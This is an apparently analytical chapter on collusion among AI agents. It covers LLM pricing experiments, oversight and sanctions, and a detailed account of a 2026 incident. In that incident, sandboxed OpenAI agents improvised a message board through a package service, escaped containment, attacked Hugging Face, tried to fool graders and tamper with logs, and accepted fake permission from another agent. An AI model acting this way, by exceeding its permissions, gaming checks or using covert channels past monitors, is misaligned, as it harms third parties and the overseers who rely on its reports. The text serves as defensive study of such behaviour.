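Keppo and colleagues varied the conditions that should affect prices in theory, using a 32-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1. Two sellers settled 22% above the competitive price when told to value future profit, and at the competitive price when told to care only about current profit. With three sellers, prices were 36% above the competitive level, compared with 11% for four and 3% for five. The groups of five never settled on a common price within 1,000 periods.

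Hiding one seller's past prices from the other cut the increase from 22% to 7%. With GPT-5-mini, the increase was still 42% after the same change, down from 57%. The GPT-5-mini sellers that could see everything charged 2.31 on average, well above the price that would have maximized their joint profit, so some of that increase lowered their joint profit.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, also found that prices depended on the setup. Agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and chose one price per period could keep prices high. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally updated a range of prices to draw from, moved toward competitive prices. The two setups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing rivals' prices.

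The tests also included UCB, a simple learning algorithm that uses only its own past profits. Two copies kept prices near the maximum allowed. High prices alone therefore don't show that sellers are reasoning about each other, or even that they have noticed each other.

### The same market with and without a channel

To judge what a restriction on messages achieves, we need to compare the same agents with and without a way to talk. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison in a simulated metals market with five language-model agents as sellers and five as buyers. Each lot of metal was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, which made the competitive price $90. In each of 30 rounds, sellers named asking prices, buyers made bids, and the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices.

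In ten sessions, each GPT-4.1 seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, and in another ten they could not send messages. Sellers who could talk asked for more than $90 on average throughout, and their asking prices grew more alike. Without messages, asking prices were no longer above the competitive level after the first ten rounds, although the sellers' private reasoning still showed some inclination to cooperate.

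The researchers also tried two changes to the version with messages. In one, an overseer agent read every message, and the sellers knew they could lose their licenses for colluding. In the other, the chief executive threatened in a note to decommission sellers with poor profit margins.

| Condition | Average trade price (95% interval) | Sellers' total profit (95% interval) |
| :- | :- | :- |
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 (385–919) |
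| Messages | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 (381–521) |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 (258–481) |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 (200–593) |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 (326–579) |

Removing the channel clearly changed sellers' asking prices, but its effect on the prices buyers paid is less certain because the intervals for the first two rows overlap. Sellers who could talk were more willing to coordinate but earned less on average, probably because they held out for high prices and made fewer sales.

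The sellers without a channel had a harder task than the pairs in the pricing experiments because they had to coordinate in a group of five, had only 30 rounds, and faced buyers who could refuse to pay. Keppo and colleagues' groups of five also had trouble coordinating. Restricting messages may therefore work best when many agents have little time to learn from each other, and worst when two agents interact for a long time.

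The overseer's job was similar to that of a monitor at a relaying hub. Trade prices were about $4 lower when the overseer read the messages, but its oversight made almost no difference when the sellers were also under pressure to make a profit. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that pressure may lead sellers to align their strategies without explicit communication. Each seller could instead have raised its price only because of the threat, in which case there was no collusion for the overseer to find.

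### Choosing the same answer without contact

Some coordination doesn't even require agents to see each other's results. Suppose two people win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Random guessing would succeed 1% of the time, but people do much better because many choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions from two earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The main comparison used seven open-weight models from three families. When told only to pick an answer, the models matched each other more often than people did. When told to coordinate, they were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where many of the obvious answers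 depended on culture. They did as well as people or better when asked to choose the most culturally relevant option.

Models from the same family matched substantially more often than a mixed group. A simple calculation shows why shared training could have this effect. If a model chooses option $j$ with probability $p_j$, two copies choose the same option with probability

$$\sum_j p_j^2.$$

A model that chooses among three options with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% will make the same choice as its copy about 82% of the time, even if neither copy reasons about the other or has been told that it exists. If a different model has the same probabilities but a different most likely option, the two match only about 9% of the time. But different models are often trained on similar text, so many of their most likely choices may be the same.

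When Aharon and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, coordination did not clearly improve and sometimes got worse. This is to be expected if matching comes mainly from shared habits. The larger model often wrote a long justification and then fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option in a shuffled list. A hub could make that rule useless by giving each agent the options in a different order, but removing every cue that might lead two copies to the same choice would be much harder.

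Shared habits can also produce a code, as the tests on copies of GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol showed, but those habits can't convey a fact that only one copy has learned.

### From rival sellers to agents on one team

The results of the market experiments don't apply directly to a team of agents working for one developer. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) counts market collusion as one of at least two broad forms of collusion among AI systems. In a market, every seller has a motive to coordinate because all of them gain from higher prices. On a team, the developer has usually told the agents to pursue the same legitimate goal, and they can only collude if they also want something the overseer would reject. The market experiments don't show how often that happens.

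Prices are also unusually easy to coordinate on because they are single numbers that each seller can see, and sellers set them hundreds of times with immediate feedback. An agent that writes a report once doesn't get this repeated feedback.

Some team jobs do have a similar structure. Suppose two agents repeatedly review each other's code, and each scores well when its own work passes. If both approve everything, each earns 10 per round. An agent that reports a real fault in the other's work gets a bonus that raises its score to 15 for that round, but the other agent reviews strictly from then on, and both earn 6 per round. These payoffs are the same as the sellers', so two sufficiently patient reviewers could keep approving bad code without ever discussing it.

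The developer has more control here than a regulator has over a market. If the developer raises the bonus so that reporting a fault earns 30 instead of 15, the patience threshold rises from 0.56 to 0.83. The developer can also change the pairs. If an agent cares fully about future rounds but has only a 50% chance of meeting the same partner each time, its effective $\delta$ is 0.5, which is too low to sustain the arrangement.

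Changing partners would work less well if the new partner could find out what happened and continue the punishment. A hub can help by hiding reviewers' identities and past decisions from the agents while keeping them for the overseer. Agents should find it harder to recognize one another in anonymous reports than in a shared conversation, but copies of one model might still recognize their own style. Anonymity also doesn't stop reviewers from being lenient by habit, without expecting anything in return.

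### Policing results instead of messages

The main reply to tacit coordination is that an overseer can watch what agents do and change what they gain from it, even with no messages to read. Reading the agents' private reasoning may also help, but *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) concludes from tests of nine models that it can't be the only safeguard.

Garra compared three ways to bring prices down. A warning in the prompt reduced prices but didn't eliminate pricing above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the sellers' profits, as if a regulator might catch and fine them, brought prices close to the competitive level under the prompt that had produced the highest prices. Adding a third seller that set its prices at random had the strongest effect. These results come from one inexpensive model, but they suggest that changing the incentives or the participants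 works better than warning the agents.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of sanctions. It builds on *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which agents divided up a market without communicating directly. Two firms each decide how much of two products to make, and their output determines the prices. Each firm can specialize in one product and leave the other to its rival, rather than compete on both.

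The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes. In the first, the agents simply maximized profit. In the second, their prompts contained a written ban on collusion and market division. In the third, a program that used no language model checked the public record of output and market shares and penalized firms that seemed to be dividing the market. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and finally a temporary suspension. It could return to good standing if the market became more competitive.

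| Result | No rules | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Severe collusion fell from 45 runs without rules to 5 with sanctions, and the average score improved in all six combinations of models. The written ban had no reliable effect overall. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Shared training may help agents coordinate when they have no contact, but it seems to matter less when they can learn from each other's results.

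Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect of sanctions with a simple condition. If $p$ is the probability that the overseer detects and punishes collusion, $S$ the cost of the punishment and $\Delta\pi$ the gain from colluding, collusion doesn't pay when

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi.$$

In the example with two sellers, each gains 4 a week by colluding. If the overseer catches them a quarter of the time, the penalty has to cost each seller at least 16.

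The threat of sanctions alone did not make the agents comply from the start. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 427 fines and 303 warnings. Every round, it also told the agents their status, what it was monitoring and how to recover. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from clear feedback about what counted as a violation, which the written ban didn't provide.

Another weakness is that the program and the final score both measured collusion partly by how much each firm specialized and how far one firm dominated each product. Agents could have learned to avoid these patterns while colluding in some other way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds, and they haven't yet tested larger groups or firms that can talk to each other.

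Written bans do sometimes reduce collusion. When Keppo and colleagues told pairs of GPT-5 mini sellers to avoid collusion, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above the production cost of 1.00. In the study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, however, a written ban was followed by more collusion between two GPT-5 mini firms, with the average score rising from 2.93 to 3.60. One possible reason for the difference is that a seller can obviously comply by cutting its price, whereas it is less clear how much of each product a firm should make to avoid dividing a market. Keppo and colleagues had only five runs per condition, and their sellers overreacted by charging far less than the competitive price.

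On a team, sanctions would have to take a different form. A fine matters to an agent trying to maximize profit, and a lower score might matter to one trying to maximize its score. An agent with some other aim might not care about either, so the overseer would have to limit what it can do or remove it. Punishing one copy of an agent may also have little effect on the next copy if that copy has no record of what happened.

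The overseer also needs to know what honest work would have looked like. In these markets, researchers can calculate the competitive outcome and compare it with what the agents did. Nobody can do that for most software projects, but an overseer can create a partial benchmark by planting known faults in some of the code. If two reviewers each normally catch 80% of such faults and work independently, both should miss a given fault about 4% of the time. A much higher rate would justify investigating, although two copies of one model may miss the same faults without colluding.

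## Isolated agents that communicated through shared tools: the 2026 OpenAI incident

In 2026, agents at OpenAI found a communication channel that nobody had planned, and hundreds of them used it to organize an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report that August, OpenAI called this the first known case of a group of automated agents going on the offensive without authorization.

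The agents in the attack were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and has to exploit it to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, which proves that the attack worked. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities. The agents had no direct internet access, but they sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package service that fetched software for them and stored copies.

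### A note about a missing file

The channel first appeared during training, two months before the attack. On May 12, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It thought an agent in another sandbox might have the file, so it left a note in the package service asking for it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for the public, quotes the agent's reasoning that the note probably wouldn't work.

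Other agents found notes like this the next day and began adding their own. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the service, partly by using information from the notes. A month later, they gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI had several chances to notice this activity.

| Date | What staff or alarms picked up | What happened next |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, as well as forbidden internet access | The news did not reach the leaders who later handled the July 5 incident |
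| June 27 | An alarm went off over network scanning, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | The service had crashed under the agents' traffic, and responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in | OpenAI took the service offline, removed a credential that the agents shared, rebuilt the service and resumed evaluations on July 7 |
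| July 19 | An alarm went off over unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and, a day later, connected them to the attack on Hugging Face |

Better detection of coded messages would have made no difference, because the agents wrote in readable, if heavily abbreviated, English, and responders had found the board two weeks before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. OpenAI had no rule for what on-call staff should do when agents that were supposed to be working alone turned out to be in contact.

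### A second board within a day

The rebuilt service started without the old messages. OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents, and within a day some of them were leaving messages for each other again. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later studied this period on OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they traced the main message board to an agent that had concluded its task was impossible and asked the others for ideas.

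Three hours after that request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% used the board. But of the 533 agents that were on the board while the attack was under way and had been there for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% took part.

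The agents divided up the work. One long-running agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents asked each other to wait while one of them used a shared resource, and gave each other a chance to veto risky plans, although one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. Some agents near the end of their budgets ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks so the others could learn from the results.

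Apart from its size, this group closely fit Drexler's conditions for easy collusion. About 95% of the agents ran on the same internal research model. They could talk freely, kept the same names for days, and could see each other's results. Drexler also hoped a single defector could spoil a scheme, but that didn't happen here. OpenAI quotes agents that called the attack unethical and quit, but none of them alerted a person. In all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases of an agent considering doing so. Some of those agents thought they had no way to report anything, which an overseer could easily change.

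The board mattered most when agents used it to share facts. On July 10, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for everyone. Drexler thought restricting communication could block this kind of new shared knowledge. Other steps didn't depend on the board. On July 9, for example, two agents independently took full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox.

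Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent could not have reached alone. They couldn't determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By July 13, the agents still hadn't achieved their main goal of finding a general way to fool the test's scoring system.

We also can't tell from how the attack ended whether removing its coordinators would have stopped it. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents shut down at the same moment, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and activity on the board dropped. All eleven of the most important coordinators had stopped by then, but so many ordinary members had stopped too that we can't isolate the effect of losing the coordinators.

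### The link missing from the diagram

OpenAI's design had no links between agents, which is the strictest topology possible. But each agent had a link to the package service, where it could leave something that the others could see. In effect, the system was a star, with the package service as a hub that relayed messages without a monitor. It connected all 719,400 pairs among the 1,200 agents in two steps.

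In its first public statement on the incident, OpenAI said that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment" where the only network access was for installing packages through this service. That exception connected every agent through the kind of leak that Lampson described in 1973.

The first board relied on a shared credential that OpenAI had given the agents for installing packages, not on a software flaw. The credential also let agents write files that others could read, so patching every known bug would have left this channel open. The repairs in July removed the credential and blocked the flaws that agents had used to gain more control. But the service still didn't keep its users' activity separate, and the second board needed only the minimal access that any agent had for installing packages. Agents could already see traces of others installing software before they exchanged any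 messages.

To know a system's real topology, a developer therefore has to list every resource that agents share, including those that connect agents running at different times. An agent can leave a note in storage for a later agent to read, and agents in later evaluations used credentials that earlier ones had posted. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrator access.

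Erasing the storage doesn't erase what a model has learned. OpenAI had trained the main model while the first board existed, so the agents that built the second board may have been more inclined to look for such a channel. That would help explain how quickly the second board appeared, although an agent that had an impossible task and could see a shared service might have had the same idea anyway.

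The agents' channel carried around 6,000 files, many of them compressed archives or programs, whereas covert channels in computer security often leak only a few bits at a time. Heavy traffic makes a coalition easier to detect, because an overseer can notice it without understanding any of the messages. The volume of the agents' activity on the first board crashed the service, and a limit on how much each agent could write would probably have exposed it much earlier. Such a limit would be less effective against agents that only needed to pass on a password.

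Some critics thought the agents should never have had access to the service. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack, a trade publication, that agents could instead have asked a person or another agent outside the sandbox for packages, and that intermediary would have put them in a read-only location. This would have prevented agents from writing notes. If agents shared that location, though, each new package would still reveal something about what another agent had requested, so giving each agent its own would be safer. An intermediary would also slow down any job that needs many packages.

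### Why the agents looked for each other

Most of the agents that used the board were stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the intended vulnerability. That is more than 22%, perhaps because OpenAI's grader checked only whether the flag was right, so an agent could pass such a task by another route.

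Within hours of starting the second board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. They could have submitted those flags and passed, but they had read ExploitGym's published paper and believed that the grader would also check how they got them. They spent days looking for a way around this check, which didn't exist. Most of the harm they did fell on Hugging Face, so a measure such as the regret in *Colosseum* would have missed it.

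Persistence made this worse. OpenAI had trained the main model to keep working for a long time, and found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to end up on the board. An agent that gives up quickly on an impossible task has less time to discover other agents.

OpenAI also trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes that this habit carried over to settings where the tool was turned off. When it reviewed past training runs, it found rare cases in which agents improvised a way to communicate. Typically, one agent saved a note in a shared system, either as a reminder to itself or to test the system. A second agent found the note, realized that other agents were present, and replied. Training then reinforced this behavior.

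This explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading agents' reasoning after the fact. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the collaboration tool and one without, and compare how often they improvise communication channels. OpenAI describes no such test, and the outside investigators did not examine how the behavior arose in training.

OpenAI doesn't see communication between agents as inherently a problem, because agents that share a job need to exchange information. The problem, in its view, was that agents with separate tasks worked together outside the official tool. This distinction is reasonable but can be hard for a monitor to apply, because the first note was a request for a missing file, and an agent that answered it would have looked like a helpful colleague.

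Counting incidents wouldn't have given much warning. In one of the training runs that produced the main model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly flat, while the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 in every 10,000 agent runs contain an unauthorized message throughout training, but the number that pass on data rises from one to five. A monitor that reports only the total will show nothing unusual, so it also has to grade the seriousness of what agents send each other.

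Once the agents were in contact, they also took on each other's goals. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent paused because it recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized. Another agent then posted permission to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as if it came from someone with the authority to give that permission. A blocking hub would have stopped the message, but a relaying hub would have delivered it unless a monitor had recognized in time that no agent had that authority.

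### Whom the agents tried to deceive

OpenAI and the outside investigators agree that the agents' deception mostly targeted automated systems. OpenAI found little sign that the agents tried to mislead human reviewers. Wijk and colleagues searched their transcripts for such attempts and found only rare, weak examples. In the clearest cases, agents submitted malicious files or code to Hugging Face with harmless-sounding descriptions. Another agent hesitated to share a method, partly because wider use might lead to a fix.

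By contrast, attempts to get past automated checks were common. The agents often reasoned about how to avoid security systems at both companies, and at least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own work. In every case the investigators saw, the aim was to trick the scorer.

The two accounts differ on whether any of this tampering worked. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found false results in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Part of the difference may be definitional, since a log can accurately record a false result. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but more careful tampering would have been harder to find. A hub's complete record is good evidence only if agents can't influence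 what goes into it.

OpenAI's main explanation for why the agents attacked Hugging Face is that they were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think most of them wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts, and it judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. Nobody checked these labels carefully by hand. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the two motives overlap and OpenAI also writes that concern about the grader kept many agents going after they had the right flag.

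The agents rarely planned to deceive people, which is somewhat reassuring. They also discussed their cheating openly in their written reasoning, where a monitor could catch it. But in a large system, programs and models do most of the overseeing, because nobody can read thousands of transcripts that each run to millions of words. An agent that will deceive a grader to get a better score may also deceive the monitor at a hub. And the agents may have rarely planned to deceive people simply because they didn't expect anyone to look.

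### Limits of the outside review

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their review covered June 26 to July 13, but nearly all of their evidence dates from July 7 or later. The figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages therefore leave out the first board. The agreed scope excluded the origins of the behavior in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response.

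The investigators depended on OpenAI for data. The company supplied about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main board, which the investigators estimate contain a bit over 90% of the agents' activity there. They could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI could also remove any information that wasn't already public, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts they point out. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They also acknowledge that, when making judgment calls about the text, they considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting reviewers.

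A bigger problem is that the investigators had so much text to read that they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators saw no sign that their assistants lied, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. Using another company's model would have reduced that risk, though not the risk of ordinary errors.

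The investigators wrote their report without seeing OpenAI's, but agreement between the two is not fully independent evidence, because both rely on OpenAI's records and OpenAI drew on the investigators' work. The basic story has better support, because Hugging Face detected the break-in by itself and disclosed it on July 16, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

### What OpenAI changed, and its October tests

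Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code. It removed the package service from the environment where the agents had used it, required stronger sandboxes, and added a second, independent layer of network restrictions. It also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This monitoring takes a lot of computing power.

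OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitor with this incident in mind. The June 27 alarm also shows that an alert may not lead to action. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

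The new arrangements were tested on September 20. A model in an ordinary training task had to find information about a person from clues in a blog. When its searches failed, it got through a gap in the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026). 虎嗅网's *Agent是关不住的* (2026) adds that someone stopped the run about two and a half hours after the confirmed alert. OpenAI then paused all use of its strongest models with tools, including in training and testing, and resumed on October 1, after 11 days.

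On October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had used its strongest models to attack its own containment. In some of these tests, agents ran in separate virtual machines with no network connection and no writable shared files, and OpenAI told them to exchange a piece of test information. They succeeded by using hardware that the machines shared. Most of the channels were slow and hard to use.

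The conditions favored the agents. Most of the tests named the channel to use or supplied a method for sending and reading messages, according to 凤凰网. In another test, agents received only a broad list of possible weaknesses and worked out the rest themselves. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI also gave its agents source code and details of known vulnerabilities. The tests therefore show what these models can do with help and instructions, but provide little evidence about whether agents would try it on their own.

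Even so, they mean that a developer has to consider shared physical machines as well as shared software services. Giving each agent its own hardware could rule out these channels, but it would be expensive for tens of thousands of agents.

OpenAI's most visible change was to stop letting frontier models go online during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The models now practice browsing in an offline copy of the web. This makes it much harder for agents to reach a company like Hugging Face, but it doesn't stop two agents on the same machine from finding each other.

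OpenAI is also trying to weaken agents' motive to coordinate. It has begun rewarding models for recognizing a broken task and either asking for clarification or stopping, and it is building training environments that teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. If nearly all the traffic on the July board was about tasks that no model had solved, removing such tasks or giving agents an acceptable way to give up might prevent more coordination than closing any single channel. The training has to generalize, however, and OpenAI attributes the incident to an earlier lesson about teamwork that generalized in a way nobody intended.

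## When the hub itself organizes the collusion: the human record

A developer who closes every side channel still has to trust the hub. The cryptographic proofs for mediated protocols hold only if the mediator is honest, and human markets have a long history of dishonest mediators.

In a hub-and-spoke cartel, competitors coordinate through a company they all do business with, such as a supplier or a retailer, rather than directly with each other as in an ordinary cartel, so their contacts form a star. Clark (2024), in *Hub and Spoke Cartels*, notes that many recently prosecuted cartels worked this way and traces the American cases back to 1939. Harrington, in *How Do Hub-and-Spoke Cartels Operate?*, compares nine such cartels to find out how the firms reach an understanding and what the hub contributes.

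### Toys "R" Us and the warehouse clubs

In the early 1990s, Toys "R" Us sold about 20% of all toys in the United States and bought about 30% of the large toy makers' output. Its newest competitors were warehouse clubs such as Costco, which sold toys for as little as 9% above cost, while Toys "R" Us averaged close to 30% above cost. The toy makers liked the clubs. Mattel's sales to them grew by 87% between 1989 and 1991, and several makers wanted to depend less on their biggest customer.

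Toys "R" Us wanted the makers to stop selling the clubs the products it stocked. The clubs would get only special items, such as a doll bundled with accessories, so that shoppers couldn't easily compare prices. But each maker feared that if it complied, its rivals would take the clubs' business.

The Federal Trade Commission's 1998 *Opinion of the Commission*, by Chairman Pitofsky, describes how Toys "R" Us overcame this fear. The retailer met the makers separately and told each one that it was talking to the others. Roger Goddu, the executive in charge, testified that he carried the message "I'll stop if they stop" from one maker to another. Mattel agreed first, in October 1991, and an internal memo recorded that its promise was "based on the fact that competition would do the same." Toys "R" Us then used Mattel's promise to persuade others. At least seven makers joined.

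Toys "R" Us also policed the arrangement. When a toy maker found a rival's regular products in a club, it called Toys "R" Us, which took the complaint to the rival. On July 17, 1992, the retailer's chairman told Mattel's chief executive that competitors had seen Mattel toys in the clubs. Mattel then stopped filling club orders it had already accepted. Toys "R" Us also canceled an order for a Today's Kids toy that was selling well because the clubs had the toy too.

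The boycott worked. Costco's toy sales rose by 51% between 1991 and 1993, but fell by 1.6% once the boycott took hold, while its total sales grew by 19.5%. Mattel's sales to the clubs dropped from over $23 million in 1991 to $7.5 million in 1993. Pitofsky cites an estimate that Toys "R" Us customers would have saved $55 million a year if the company had cut its margins on its 500 best-selling toys to Costco's level.

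The toy makers had little direct contact with each other, although the heads of Hasbro and Tyco compared their policies in 1992. Commissioner Swindle, in *Toys "R" Us, Inc*, doubted that the makers had agreed among themselves at all. He objected that nearly all the evidence came from the retailer's own executives, and that the makers had made their commitments to the retailer, not to one another. The retailer argued that each maker had its own reason to please its most important customer.

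In *Toys "R" Us, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Wood, 2000), an appeals court upheld the Commission's decision. The court accepted that some evidence favored the company's version, but it only had to decide whether substantial evidence supported the Commission's. The toy makers had abruptly given up a profitable outlet, and executives had testified that they would do so only if their rivals did the same.

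An overseer could face a similar puzzle if several outer agents in a star all followed a harmful instruction from an orchestrator. The agents might have a pact, or each might only be obeying the orchestrator. A monitor that looked only for signs of a pact would miss the second possibility.

### What a hub adds to a cartel

The same elements recur in other decided cases, which CentroCompetencia's *Hub-and-Spoke Collusion*, a Chilean guide to the subject, describes.

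| Case | Hub | Why each firm expected the others to comply | What discouraged breaches |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Interstate Circuit (US, 1939) | A cinema chain | Its letter to eight film distributors named all eight | It threatened to keep a distributor's films out of its cinemas |
| Toys "R" Us (US, 1998) | A retailer | It carried promises from maker to maker | It passed on complaints and canceled orders |
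| Argos and Littlewoods (UK, 2003) | The toy maker Hasbro | Hasbro gave each retailer assurances about the other | The retailers checked each other's catalogs and asked Hasbro to step in |
| Supermarkets (Chile, 2019) | Chicken suppliers | Each chain knew that the others followed the same pricing rule | The chains reported deviations to the suppliers |

The hub's most important contribution seems to be assuring each participant that it won't be acting alone. In Harrington's account of the Interstate case, as CentroCompetencia summarizes it, the plan depended on telling each distributor that the others had received the same request, because none would have gained by complying alone.

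This makes the stag hunt experiment by El Mir and colleagues less reassuring for developers. In that experiment, agents mostly stopped cooperating when they knew that a star network kept some messages from them, but they had no way to learn what the others intended. An orchestrator could restore their confidence by telling each agent what the others had promised, much as Goddu did for the toy makers.

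Hubs can also be hard to catch because their work gives them good reasons to talk to everyone. As CentroCompetencia explains, British courts look for three steps: firm A tells hub B its plans, B tells firm C, and C uses the information. They also ask whether A meant B to pass the information on and whether C knew how B had obtained it. An orchestrator's ordinary job follows the same three steps, since it reads one agent's results and writes instructions that another agent acts on. Even a complete log of those steps might not show whether they served a legitimate purpose.

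### Tirole's model of a bribed supervisor

Toys "R" Us recruited its suppliers, but the people a hub is supposed to watch can also recruit the hub. In 1986, the economist Jean Tirole modeled this problem with a principal who wants a job done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent for the principal. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the agent wants to hide. The supervisor can't forge this proof but can suppress it, and the agent can pay the supervisor to do so.

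Suppose a job costs a contractor 100 if it is hard and 60 if it is easy, and the principal can't tell which it is. The principal pays 100 to be sure the contractor will accept, so the contractor makes a profit of 40 on an easy job. If the supervisor proves the job is easy, the principal pays only 60. The contractor would therefore pay up to 40 to keep the proof hidden. A supervisor on a fixed wage gains nothing by reporting, so a bribe of 20, for example, leaves each of them 20 better off.

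The principal can prevent this by rewarding the supervisor for producing proof. Let $G$ be what the agent gains from silence and $k$ the share of a bribe that is still worth something to the supervisor after the cost of keeping it secret. The contractor can't outbid the principal if the reward $r$ satisfies

$$r \ge kG.$$

If bribes lose no value in transfer, the reward must be at least 40. The proof saves the principal only 40, so the principal gains nothing from having a supervisor. If bribes lose half their value, a reward of 20 is enough, and the principal keeps the other 20.

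Random checks can replace part of the reward. If an audit exposes suppressed proof with probability $q$, and the supervisor then loses $P$, the condition becomes

$$r + qP \ge kG.$$

With $k = 1$, a one-in-ten chance of exposure and a penalty of 200 would reduce the necessary reward from 40 to 20. The principal could also reduce $G$, for instance by dividing the work so that the agent gains less by hiding anything.

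A supervisor can also take a bribe to stop looking. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this possibility to Tirole's model and found that the principal can ignore it if monitoring is cheap and likely to produce evidence. In the example, suppose half of all jobs are easy and a supervisor who looks finds proof in half of those. A reward of 40 is then worth an average of 10 per inspection, so a supervisor who has to spend 12 on each inspection won't look, even without a bribe.

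The rule against forgery matters because a reward for proof also rewards a supervisor who can fabricate it. A word-for-word log that the overseer can check is much closer to Tirole's idea of proof than an orchestrator's summary of what the agents did.

### An orchestrator or a simple program

Agents can't bribe or persuade a simple program that relays and logs messages, because it has no aims of its own. Such a program couldn't have done most of what Toys "R" Us did, such as choosing which maker to approach first, using that maker's promise to win over the next, and deciding whom to punish. But it would still have delivered "I'll stop if they stop" if Mattel had addressed those words to Hasbro. A plain relay therefore removes the organizer, but agents can still exchange such offers through it, though the relay will log them.

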